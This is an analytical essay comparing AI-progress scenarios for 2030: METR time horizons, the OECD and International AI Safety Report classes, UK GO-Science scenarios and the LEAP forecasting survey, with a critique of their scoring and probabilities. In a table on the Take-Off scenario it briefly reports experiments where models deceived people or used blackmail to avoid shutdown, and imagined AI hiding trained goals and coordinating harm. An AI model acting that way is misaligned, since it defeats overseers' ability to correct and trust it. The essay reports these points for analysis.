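Newer models have also reached the level at which the lowest class, "stalls", flattens out. On METR's original tasks, that level is 274 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes in December 2025. The comparison is uncertain because the range for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and because GPT-5's horizon is also longer on the new tasks, which would raise the plateau to 428 minutes. By May 2026, leading models were well past both figures. That month, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The other three classes have horizons of 58 hours or more in 2030, so METR would need longer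 tasks to tell which is closest to the truth.

### Scores from 1 to 5

The scenarios also rate AI on nine abilities, using a scale the OECD published in 2025. Level 5 is roughly human performance. A network of AI researchers, psychologists and other specialists developed the scale, and the OECD used it to rate the leading systems of late 2024. Hobbs and colleagues then assigned levels for 2030.

| Ability | Late 2024 and "stalls" | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
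|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No formula connects these scores to the task lengths. The paper says that the two sets of categories do not directly correspond, and that the trends were one input among many, alongside the research literature and interviews. A reader can check that eight doublings of 137 minutes come to 24 days, but can't check in the same way why creativity reaches level 4 under "continues" and stays at 3 under "slows". The 2030 scores are written outcomes expressed as numbers. The paper acknowledges this in a note under the table for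 each main scenario, which calls the scores "hypothetical".

The main scenarios also assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their present speeds relative to one another. The paper adds two variants to each class to show what happens otherwise. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems improve greatly at creativity and vision but remain poor at learning after release. The paper gives "Superintelligence" scores of ">5" for seven abilities, on a scale that ends at 5.

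### What the experts expected

Scenario writers have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues assign none because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, but they do list arguments for and against the plausibility of each class. For "stalls", they note that training ever larger models may stop producing worthwhile gains, but also that some useful new methods are likely to appear by 2030.

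The OECD also says that the set is not exhaustive, and gives the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. The four trajectories cover only futures in which progress stops, slows down, carries on or speeds up throughout the period. Their labels sound exhaustive because progress must be doing one of these things at any given time.

The paper comes closest to giving likelihoods in its interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics. The performance they expected by 2030 matched "slows" and "continues". They considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, though. Some thought AI might reach "accelerates" or even superintelligence by then, while others doubted that it would match humans within decades. The paper does not report how many experts favoured each class, so readers can't turn the answers into percentages. The answers do set the two middle classes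 apart from the two at the ends, which is more than readers learn from the word "plausible".

The paper's executive summary omits this finding. It presents the four classes as equal bullet points, calls them all plausible, and says the experts' views aligned with this assessment. It also leaves out the statements that the scenarios have no probabilities and that the set is incomplete. A minister who read only the summary would have no reason to give "continues" more attention than "stalls".

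### From the OECD to the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brought the scenarios to a larger audience. The report reviews research on advanced AI and has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It includes all four classes, with shortened descriptions and the historical parallels, and refers readers to the OECD paper for the full analysis.

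The two publications do not independently confirm each other. The report's writing team advised the OECD authors, and seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed also had roles in the report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the report, and the other six were senior advisers to it.

| Point in the OECD paper | In the Safety Report |
|---|---|
| All four classes are plausible | Kept |
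| The scenarios have no probabilities | Left out, though it says experts do not agree on which path is likeliest |
| The set is not exhaustive | Left out |
| Experts' expectations matched the two middle classes | Left out |
| Scores from 1 to 5, described as hypothetical | Left out |
| The 10% assumption behind "accelerates" | Left out |

Dropping the scores helped readers, because the scores looked like measurements. The loss of the 10% matters more, because without it "accelerates" describes AI that equals or surpasses people but doesn't indicate how much faster progress would have to become.

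Bengio and colleagues also added comparisons with people, likening AI to "expert collaborators" under "continues" and to "human-level remote workers" under "accelerates". These phrases are easier to picture than a task length, but they suggest AI that can do an employee's whole job, while METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of work with clear instructions.

The same chapter describes two different outcomes if current trends hold. In the discussion of METR's results, AI completes software tasks lasting several days by 2030. A few pages later, in the "progress continues" scenario, it performs many professional tasks that might take a person a month. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is based on an 80% success rate and the OECD's trend figures on 50%. The scenario mentions neither rate, but Bengio and colleagues warn in the main text that 80% is probably too low for many professional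 uses and that METR's tasks lack the complications of real work.

The chapter reports a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events. The question doesn't match the OECD's definition of "accelerates", so neither figure can be used directly as the probability of that trajectory.

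Some summaries reduce the four scenarios to three. The Safety Report's executive summary merges the two lower ones, so that progress could "slow or plateau", continue or accelerate, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources follows that wording in its own summary. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins kept all four labels in a briefing. The briefing also reports that the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months, a rate that only the "continues" scenario assumes throughout.

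The OECD says on its website that the paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the Safety Report. The phrase fits METR's measurements up to 2025 better than it fits the 10% acceleration or the 2030 scores, which nobody measured.

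## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios: written futures with numerical scores

The OECD presents its 2030 scores alongside a trend line that starts from METR's measurements, while the UK government's scenarios combine scores only with written descriptions. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, has published two sets of five scenarios for AI in 2030. Its staff wrote the first set quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and released it in April 2025. The second set followed in June 2026. METR's results were one of its many sources, and GO-Science stresses that the scenarios do not simply extend those results.

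### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science developed the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), using expert workshops and morphological analysis, a technique suited to problems that nobody can put into equations. Analysts split the problem into a few factors, list the possible states of each, and discard the combinations that make no sense.

Staff and experts began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": what AI can do, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how well countries cooperate. They wrote two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 possible combinations.

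They then tested each extreme against the extremes of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all. If the experts decided, for example, that very capable AI could not coexist with close global cooperation, all eight combinations containing that pair would be dropped. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted to help choose the five that were most diverse and interesting, rather than the most likely. GO-Science's chapter on method lists neither the 13 survivors nor the rejected pairs, so readers can't check whether a discarded future was incoherent or merely unfamiliar.

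The report lists the pairs that experts found most coherent, and one of the final scenarios, "AI Disappoints", goes against them. The experts thought slow progress fitted best with open access and weaker safety, but the scenario combines it with tightly controlled access and fairly good safety. However, its text describes open-source developers catching up with the big companies, which fits the experts' view better than the scenario's own score for access.

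GO-Science called the two extremes for each uncertainty an "unrealistically binary simplification" and, after choosing the scenarios, placed each scenario on five-point scales. For the 2026 set, the office treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. Two extremes for each would give 64 combinations, but the office does not describe a new round of elimination. It rewrote the old scenarios, merged two of them and added a new one.

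| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six scales with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the scenarios cover five of them. Many of the others differ too little to matter for planning, and some are incoherent. The scenarios are still far from exhaustive, and the office does not claim that they are.

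### What the scores and charts seem to measure

The Government Office for Science describes what scores of 1 and 5 mean for each uncertainty but not what 2, 3 and 4 mean, so an outsider can't check why the Slow Burn scenario gets 4 for security and not 3. The office also reports some scores inconsistently. Slow Burn's security score is 4 in its heading but "around 5" in the written description of its chart, and its access score is 3 in the scenario but 2 in an annex.

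The charts are radar charts, in which six axes run outwards from a shared centre and a line joins the scores. A larger shape doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome, because a high score is good for security but bad for labour displacement, where it means that many people lose their jobs. Even the office describes Slow Burn's chart as if small job losses were poor performance, calling the scenario "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement".

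The size of the shape also depends on the order of the axes. With six evenly spaced axes, the area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. For Slow Burn, in the order of the table, that is

(1 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (4 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 3) + (3 × 1) = 26.

Rearranging the same six scores can lower the total to 20 or raise it to 32. Augmented Growth has the largest of the five shapes, at 77. Take-Off, which has by far the most powerful AI, is at 46.

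The lowest score, 1, and the highest, 5, mark the ends of the range that the office considers plausible for 2030. Because the centre of each chart is 0, a 1 looks like almost nothing, but AI with a capability score of 1 is still "substantially more capable" than the AI of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, it writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks. An adoption score of 1 still means widespread use, and a security score of 5 still leaves some malicious use.

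The 2023 set had another kind of chart, showing how widely different groups and sectors used AI in each scenario. GO-Science explained that it took these levels from the narrative "rather than any quantitative study". The charts therefore add no evidence to the narrative, although a reader who skipped the explanation could easily think they did.

### "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off", sentence by sentence

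Neither scenario contains a citation. The Government Office for Science put its evidence in an annex, which mostly covers AI in 2025 and early 2026. Each scenario opens with a five-sentence summary, and the table compares each sentence with the closest evidence in the annex.

| Sentence in the summary | Evidence cited | What the writers added |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn:** AI handles many digital workflows as well as people but lags at key cognitive tasks | AI struggles to produce original insights and to do tasks whose results are hard to check | These limits last until 2030 |
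| People use AI widely but often restrict its access and autonomy | Many people prefer human advice, but new finance tools increasingly let AI act alone | Caution prevails |
| AI adds little to growth, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors | Productivity gains of up to 56% on some tasks, with unclear effects on the whole economy | The gains stay small and the losses contained |
| A fall in AI share prices slows the economy for a time | AI shares trade at historically high valuations | The fall, its date (2028) and the recovery |
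| China becomes more competitive with the US | China has unmatched energy production, while the US leads in computing power | The US lead may narrow |
| **Take-Off:** From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Developers use AI in AI research, with at least one moderate breakthrough | Progress feeds on itself, and does so by 2029 |
| Decades of scientific breakthroughs take years, and the economy grows strongly | Specialised AI has produced breakthroughs, but its methods transfer poorly to fields with little data | The speed and the growth |
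| The US controls access, China is close behind, and a race pushes safety aside | Export controls, military contracts and rising international tension | Who controls access, and the neglect of safety |
| AI systems hide goals that they acquired in training | Experiments in which models deceived people or resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown | The leading system does this in real use, and its operators do not notice |
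| AI controls critical systems and can coordinate to cause severe harm | Some finance tools let AI transfer assets and trade | AI gains this control and uses it for its own ends |

In every row, the evidence concerns the present or the recent past, and the writers infer from it what happens by 2030. They do this as often in Slow Burn as in Take-Off. A market crash in 2028 that hurts British investment without causing a recession is a very specific thing to foresee, even though Slow Burn's milder events may make it seem better supported.

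In the full narratives of both Take-Off and Transformation Economy, "only half of those replaced find new employment". The office cites no survey or model for that share, and a reader could mistake this unmodelled outcome for a forecast.

Growth in these two scenarios depends heavily on how each story was written. In both, AI replaces large numbers of office workers. In Transformation Economy, the unemployed spend less, and the lost demand cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought. In Take-Off, unemployment is higher, yet growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom because the rich buy luxury goods and companies invest heavily. Both stories make sense, but the office had no calculation of which effect would be larger. It says further modelling is under way.

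Some details have little to do with the band they appear in. Many young people in Slow Burn depend on AI companions for friendship and romance, but slower progress does not cause this, and something similar happens in Take-Off. The office warns that points raised in one scenario may apply to all, but a reader who looks at only one could conclude that such dependence occurs only at that speed of progress.

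### Powerful AI that few organisations use

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. But laws, culture, limited access or slow-moving organisations could keep use low even if AI became very capable, and fewer people would then lose their jobs.

None of the five scenarios combines a capability score of 4 or 5 with an adoption score of 1 or 2, although 2,500 of the 15,625 possible combinations do. That is 16% of the combinations, not a 16% probability. The office's own evidence suggests that this omission matters. The office found that AI already surpassed experts in certain domains in 2026, yet only about one in four British firms used it, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

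The 2023 set included only one scenario with very capable AI and low use, "Unpredictable Advanced AI". GO-Science gave it 5 for capability and 2 for use in the scores published with the web version. In it, open-source developers release powerful AI agents in the late 2020s, start-ups and criminals adopt them at once, and large organisations can't keep up. For 2026, the office merged this scenario into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Take-Off has an adoption score of 4, so the merger removed the combination of high capability and low use from the set.

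That future would put unusual pressure on a government. A criminal gang can use a powerful model to attack hospitals whether or not the hospitals use AI. The state would have to pay for better defences without the large productivity gains that come with capable AI in Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

### How departments have used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the scenarios, which remain "in regular demand". Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, joined the workshops for the 2026 set, but their participation doesn't show that they used the scenarios for planning. The office describes only one use in detail, by the Department of Health and Social Care.

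The health department assumed high AI capability and asked how the UK would deploy AI, govern it and benefit from it. It chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended each further into the future, and examined the effects on patients, staff and services. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and AI specialists about whether the results were credible and complete, and revised them.

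The department wanted to know how deeply the health system would adopt AI, but the three scenarios it chose have adoption scores of 4, 5 and 4. It left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two in which public opposition or cultural expectations discourage some uses of AI in healthcare. The department may have explored slow adoption in its own versions, but the three scenarios as published include no example of capable AI that hospitals hesitate to use. The case study describes the method but does not name a policy that changed as a result.

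### Likelihoods that readers supply themselves

The Government Office for Science uses scenarios to challenge officials' assumptions. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It excluded estimates of likelihood from the report's scope, a choice climate researchers have also made.

The key findings still contain some hints about what the office expects. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. This implies that the office does not expect Open Frontier to happen, but nothing in the scenario's summary indicates this, so officials have to work it out for themselves.

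A research company held workshops with 32 members of the public in three places and asked, among other things, how plausible each of the 2023 scenarios was. GO-Science reports that participants saw "AI Disrupts the Workforce" as inevitable, and some thought "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was already starting to happen. These are judgements of likelihood, but the experts had agreed only that the scenarios could happen. Participants preferred "AI Disappoints" because it frightened them less, though they disagreed about whether it was realistic. The workshops were too small to show how common these views are.

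Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) quoted the government's chief scientific adviser saying that the 2026 scenarios are not predictions, but left out the statement about likelihoods. It also described the axes as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome, which would make Slow Burn's capability score of 1 the most predictable and Take-Off's 5 the least. The capability scores only describe how capable AI becomes in each scenario.

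### How the 2023 bands aged

| 2023 scenario | Capability, use | 2026 successor | Capability, adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1, 2 | Slow Burn | 1, 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3, 3 | Open Frontier | 1, 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4, 3 | Transformation Economy | 3, 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5, 5 | Take-Off | 5, 4 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5, 2 | Merged into Take-Off | 5, 4 |
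| None | – | Augmented Growth | 3, 4 |

The same score represents different AI in the two sets of scenarios. In 2023, the lowest extreme for capability was AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. In the AI Disappoints scenario, systems in 2030 still struggled with complex reasoning, and only some organisations had managed to deploy semi-autonomous agents. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was describing systems that already "operate with high autonomy". AI had passed the lower end of the 2023 band less than three years after the office's staff wrote it.

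The office now uses a capability score of 1 for more capable AI than before. When the "Wild West" scenario became Open Frontier, the office also cut its capability score from 3 to 1 to show that progress slows there. A department that tested a policy against "capability 3" in 2025 can't compare the result with a test against "capability 3" today.

The upper end also moved. In 2023, GO-Science treated superintelligence arising from AI improving itself as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030. In 2026, rapid self-improvement drives one of the five main scenarios. The "AI bust" moved from 2025 in AI Disappoints, which GO-Science published that same year, to 2028 in Slow Burn.

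GO-Science had warned that parts of the first set of scenarios might soon become dated, and they did. Three years of data ruled out one future, although they did not show which one was coming. This weakens the office's claim that more data cannot resolve uncertainty.

Parts of the new set may become outdated just as fast. The office cites METR's time horizons, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At the lowest capability level, AI in 2030 completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. Even at the slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 24 hours, or three working days, by September 2026. But AI fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the lowest level could still be right about the work people can rely on AI to do.

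### Mathematics and the lowest capability score

A more serious problem is that the office defines a capability of 1 as AI that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In May 2026, a month before the office published that definition, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning …* (2026).

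Larger results followed in the autumn. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao discussed their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity …* (2026).

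The November proof fits the definition because two mathematicians produced it with heavy help from AI. The September proof fits much less well. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if the idea came from people, thousands of agents completed the proof in under four days, which is more than supporting a discovery.

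A better defence of the band is that mathematics is unusual because computers can check proofs, which gives developers clear feedback for training AI. The Government Office for Science cites research suggesting that such gains may not carry over to forming hypotheses or designing experiments. However, its own scale places mathematics above Slow Burn, where the examples of fields in which AI outperforms experts are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. The scale adds mathematics to these examples only at a capability of 3.

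As written, the lowest capability band no longer describes a possible 2030, since AI will not lose an ability it had in 2026. Most of the band would still hold if the office limited the clause about breakthroughs to fields where a computer can't check the answer. AI could prove famous theorems while agents remain unreliable, employers remain cautious and medicine progresses slowly. But progress in Slow Burn slows only after 2028, so a corrected version would also have to allow for what AI learns to do in the next two years.

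## The LEAP survey: putting percentages on "slow", "moderate" and "rapid"

The UK government published its scenarios without likelihoods, and members of the public supplied their own. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts and how accurate those forecasts are, wrote three bands for AI in 2030 and asked experts to put percentages on them. It published the answers in November 2025, and by early December it had changed its explanation of what the percentages meant.

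### One question and three long descriptions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a group of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists who answer five or six forecasting questions roughly once a month. The institute launched it in June 2025 as a three-year project. Members of the public and "superforecasters" answer the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first three rounds, for which they had recruited 339 experts.

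Many LEAP questions have answers that people will be able to look up, such as the share of US ride-hailing trips made in self-driving cars. No statistic measures the general speed of AI progress, so the institute described three possible worlds, each in several paragraphs. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how much people use it. A capability counts only if AI costs no more than a suitable professional and is usually at least as reliable.

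| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Largely automated labs quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
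| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

The institute asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each label at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than how likely each scenario was. In December 2030, it will ask the panel, or a similar one, which description fits best and count the votes. The average expert predicted 23% of the votes for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Experts differed considerably, with the middle half of the answers for "rapid" running from 10% to 30%.

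### How a share of votes became a chance

The reported result changed from a forecast of how panelists would vote to a forecast of events. In a footnote, Murphy and colleagues described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose each label. In the main text, they left out the panelists and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring the "rapid" scenario. When the institute announced the results on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, it also left out that "rapid" would only be the closest match among the scenarios. It gave "a 23% chance" of a rapid scenario and listed what that scenario contained, including prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer.

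The meaning of "slow" changed too. According to the executive summary, the average expert saw a 28% chance that progress "will plateau at close-to-current levels". But in the "slow" band, AI can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs, and robots unload dishwashers. Murphy and colleagues seem to have summarised the label instead of their own definition. Later in the same report, they describe the band more accurately, as a world in which AI is widely useful but not transformative.

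### "Best matches" is not "happens"

Within days, a forum user objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) that all three scenarios contained a great deal of progress and that respondents could not answer "none of these". Bouchard called even the slow scenario "extremely aggressive" and pointed to its household robots. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because the robots in the slow scenario need help and work only in some homes, but it shows that the lowest band was not a cautious minimum.

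A panelist who expects AI to stop improving altogether would have to predict many votes for "slow", because it is the nearest option. Her answer is then averaged with those of people who expect exactly what the band describes, so the 28% is not the chance that AI will be able to do half of those day-long software jobs by 2030. Similarly, a world with AI far beyond the "rapid" description still counts as "rapid".

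Uneven progress makes the middle of the range hard to judge. If AI outperforms every programmer while robots still struggle in kitchens, a panelist has to decide whether software or robots matter more. The panel's forecasts suggest how uneven progress can be. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution ten months after the report came out. Someone voting in 2030 may have to weigh results like that against robots that still fail at simple kitchen tasks.

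The percentage for a band is the chance that the band is the best match, not the chance that the items in its description come true. The chance that everything in the "rapid" description comes true can't be higher than the percentage for "rapid" and is probably much lower.

One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard on the forum, arguing that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than "slow" or more than "rapid", and that the panelists could understand this. The author added that the question was not meant for extreme outcomes, and that some respondents had taken the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But the author accepted that the report should say "best matching" wherever it gave the percentages.

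The author also defended having only three scenarios. More would make the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The institute wants each monthly survey to take an expert 30 to 40 minutes, and this question already filled more than three pages. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range. In one, panelists compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, and the experts gave a 16% chance that it would be no greater than the video recorder's.

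This is a reasonable defence of a short list, but it doesn't answer Bouchard's concern that the list may influence the answers. If the lowest option already includes dishwasher-loading robots, respondents may treat that much progress as normal and raise their forecasts. To find out whether this happened, the institute would have to give some panelists a set of scenarios that begins with almost no progress and compare the results. The author said LEAP was testing framing, and experiments on wording give good reason to do so.

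### Two forecasters with the same answer

Bouchard then raised a more basic problem, which is that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. If an election forecast gives a candidate 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%.

Two invented panelists, Ana and Ben, show what this does to the LEAP result. Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of very fast progress, in which case 90% of the panel would vote "rapid". Otherwise, she expects 10% of the panel to do so. The share she expects on average is

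0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%.

Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 26% of his colleagues to vote "rapid" because he thinks they are easily impressed. Both panelists answer 26%, although Ana sees a one-in-five chance of very fast progress and Ben sees none.

Ana could also defend an answer of 10%, since she considers that share by far the most likely. It would be her best answer if the penalty grew in proportion to her error, because 10% is also her median. But the institute penalizes the square of the error, so her best answer is her average, 26%. A panelist who has just read three pages of scenarios may not work this out.

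Disagreement within the panel also makes an unlikely band look likelier. If every panelist always recognised the right label, the expected share of votes would equal the probability. Suppose instead that one in ten gets it wrong, whether or not progress is rapid. A probability p then produces an expected share of

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p).

This formula gives 23% only if p is about 16%. But nobody knows how many panelists will misjudge progress in 2030, or even what misjudging would mean if the outcome falls between two bands, so the formula can't turn the published figure into a probability.

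### Why the institute asked about votes

The institute wants to know whose forecasts are accurate, and it pays prizes for accuracy. In 2030, people may well disagree about which of the three worlds they live in, and no official statistic will settle the question. A vote gives the institute an answer to score forecasts against. Researchers call this intersubjective scoring, because it compares a forecast with other people's judgements when there is no objective answer. The report's author added that the method relies on the wisdom of crowds, since a panel's collective view is often better than one member's.

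A predicted share can be a probability in one sense. If Ana expects on average 26% of the panel to vote "rapid", then in her view a panelist picked at random in December 2030 has a 26% chance of voting that way. The institute could therefore have correctly written "a 23% chance" if it had added that this was the chance of a randomly chosen expert voting "rapid".

The author still defended presenting the results as probabilities, with "best matching" added. But by 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute corrected its forum announcement in the same way, and Bouchard thanked it for both changes.

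Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the corrected sentence in a blog post that December, while Aigazine gave the uncorrected version, that experts were putting "23% odds" on rapid progress by 2030. The corrected sentence is clumsier, so a journalist in a hurry would probably shorten it back to the wrong one.

Rewording the report also can't correct the survey answers. If researchers who knew the survey well could mistake a share of votes for a probability, panelists could have done the same when answering. The 23% may therefore be an average of predictions about votes and predictions about the world, in unknown proportions.

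In a later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when the "rapid" scenario would arrive. They did not have to choose among three bands for a single year, but someone still has to decide when such a mixed set of abilities has arrived.

### Economists' probabilities: 39, 47 and 14 per cent

Several of the LEAP researchers also worked on the March 2026 study of economists. Karger and colleagues kept the three descriptions but asked for probabilities. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would consider each scenario the best overall match in 2030, and their three answers had to add up to 100%. The researchers told them to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. Respondents also saw early LEAP results, in which the average expert expected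 about 30% of panelists to choose "slow", 48% "moderate" and 22% "rapid".

On average, the economists gave "slow" 38.6%, "moderate" 47.4% and "rapid" 14.0%, but these averages don't describe a view that most of them share. A quarter of them gave "slow" no more than 16.8%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. For "rapid", the corresponding figures were 6.7% and 20%.

The evidence suggests that the new question explains at most part of the fall in "rapid" from 23% to 14%. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shortened version of the economists' survey. Its median economist gave "rapid" 20%, twice the 10% given by the median economist in the main study. The two groups had the same scenarios and much the same question, so who answered, or when, made a large difference.

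The main sample is also small. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds and ended up with 69 economists, perhaps because the survey took about eight hours. These economists were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for experience and region, but they could not correct for everything else that might make someone willing to take such a long survey about AI.

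Asking for probabilities removed the confusion with vote shares, but the probability that a scenario is the best match is still not the probability that it happens. In the opening section of the summary they published with the paper, Karger and colleagues give the rapid scenario a 14% chance of "materializing". Later in the summary, they correctly give 14% as the chance that it "most closely" matches the world. The institute had corrected the LEAP report less than four months earlier.

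### Growth and work in each band

As with growth, the economists forecast labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) once for each band and once with no assumption about AI.

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029** (median) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Middle half of economists | 1.5–2.2% | 2.2–3.0% | 2.9–4.5% | 2.0–3.0% |
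| Typical low and high estimates | Not asked | Not asked | 1.2–5.5% | 1.0–4.0% |
| **Participation, start of 2030** (median) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Middle half of economists | 60.0–62.4% | 59.0–61.7% | 56.4–61.0% | 60.0–62.5% |
| Typical low and high estimates | Not asked | Not asked | 54.7–62.3% | 57.3–65.0% |
| **Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049** (median) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
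| Typical low and high estimates | Not asked | Not asked | 1.0–7.0% | 0.4–5.0% |
| **Participation, start of 2050** (median) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Typical low and high estimates | Not asked | Not asked | 45.5–61.0% | 50.0–65.0% |

The table contains two kinds of range. The "middle half" rows show how much the economists' central forecasts differ from one another. The low and high estimates show how unsure a typical economist is, with a 10% chance that the result falls below the low figure and a 10% chance that it exceeds the high one. Economists were asked for these estimates only under the "rapid" scenario and with no scenario assumed. The 2.2–3.0% range for growth in the "moderate" scenario therefore shows how closely economists agree and shouldn't be read as the likely range of growth.

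Growth forecasts differ less between the bands than their descriptions suggest. One reason is that the bands describe what AI can do, while growth depends on how widely people use it. Even under "rapid", the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24% of US working hours in 2030, against 8% under "slow". In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres take years to build.

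### Why the medians need not add up

The three growth forecasts for 2025–2029, weighted by the probabilities of their bands, average about 2.5%, the same as the economists' forecast made without assuming a scenario. For participation in 2050, the weighted average is 57.6%, and the forecast made without assuming a scenario is 58.3%.

The close match on growth shows that the economists' final answers were coherent, but it doesn't show that they were right. Karger and colleagues checked whether each respondent's forecasts for the bands were consistent with the forecast made without the bands. They invited respondents whose forecasts were inconsistent to revise them, and removed some of the forecasts that stayed inconsistent.

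The medians could also have failed to match without anyone making a mistake. Three invented economists, each perfectly consistent, are enough to show why.

| | Chance of "rapid" | Growth if not rapid | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 10% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Economist B | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Economist C | 70% | 2% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Group | 30% (average) | 2% (median) | 4% (median) | 2.2% (median) |

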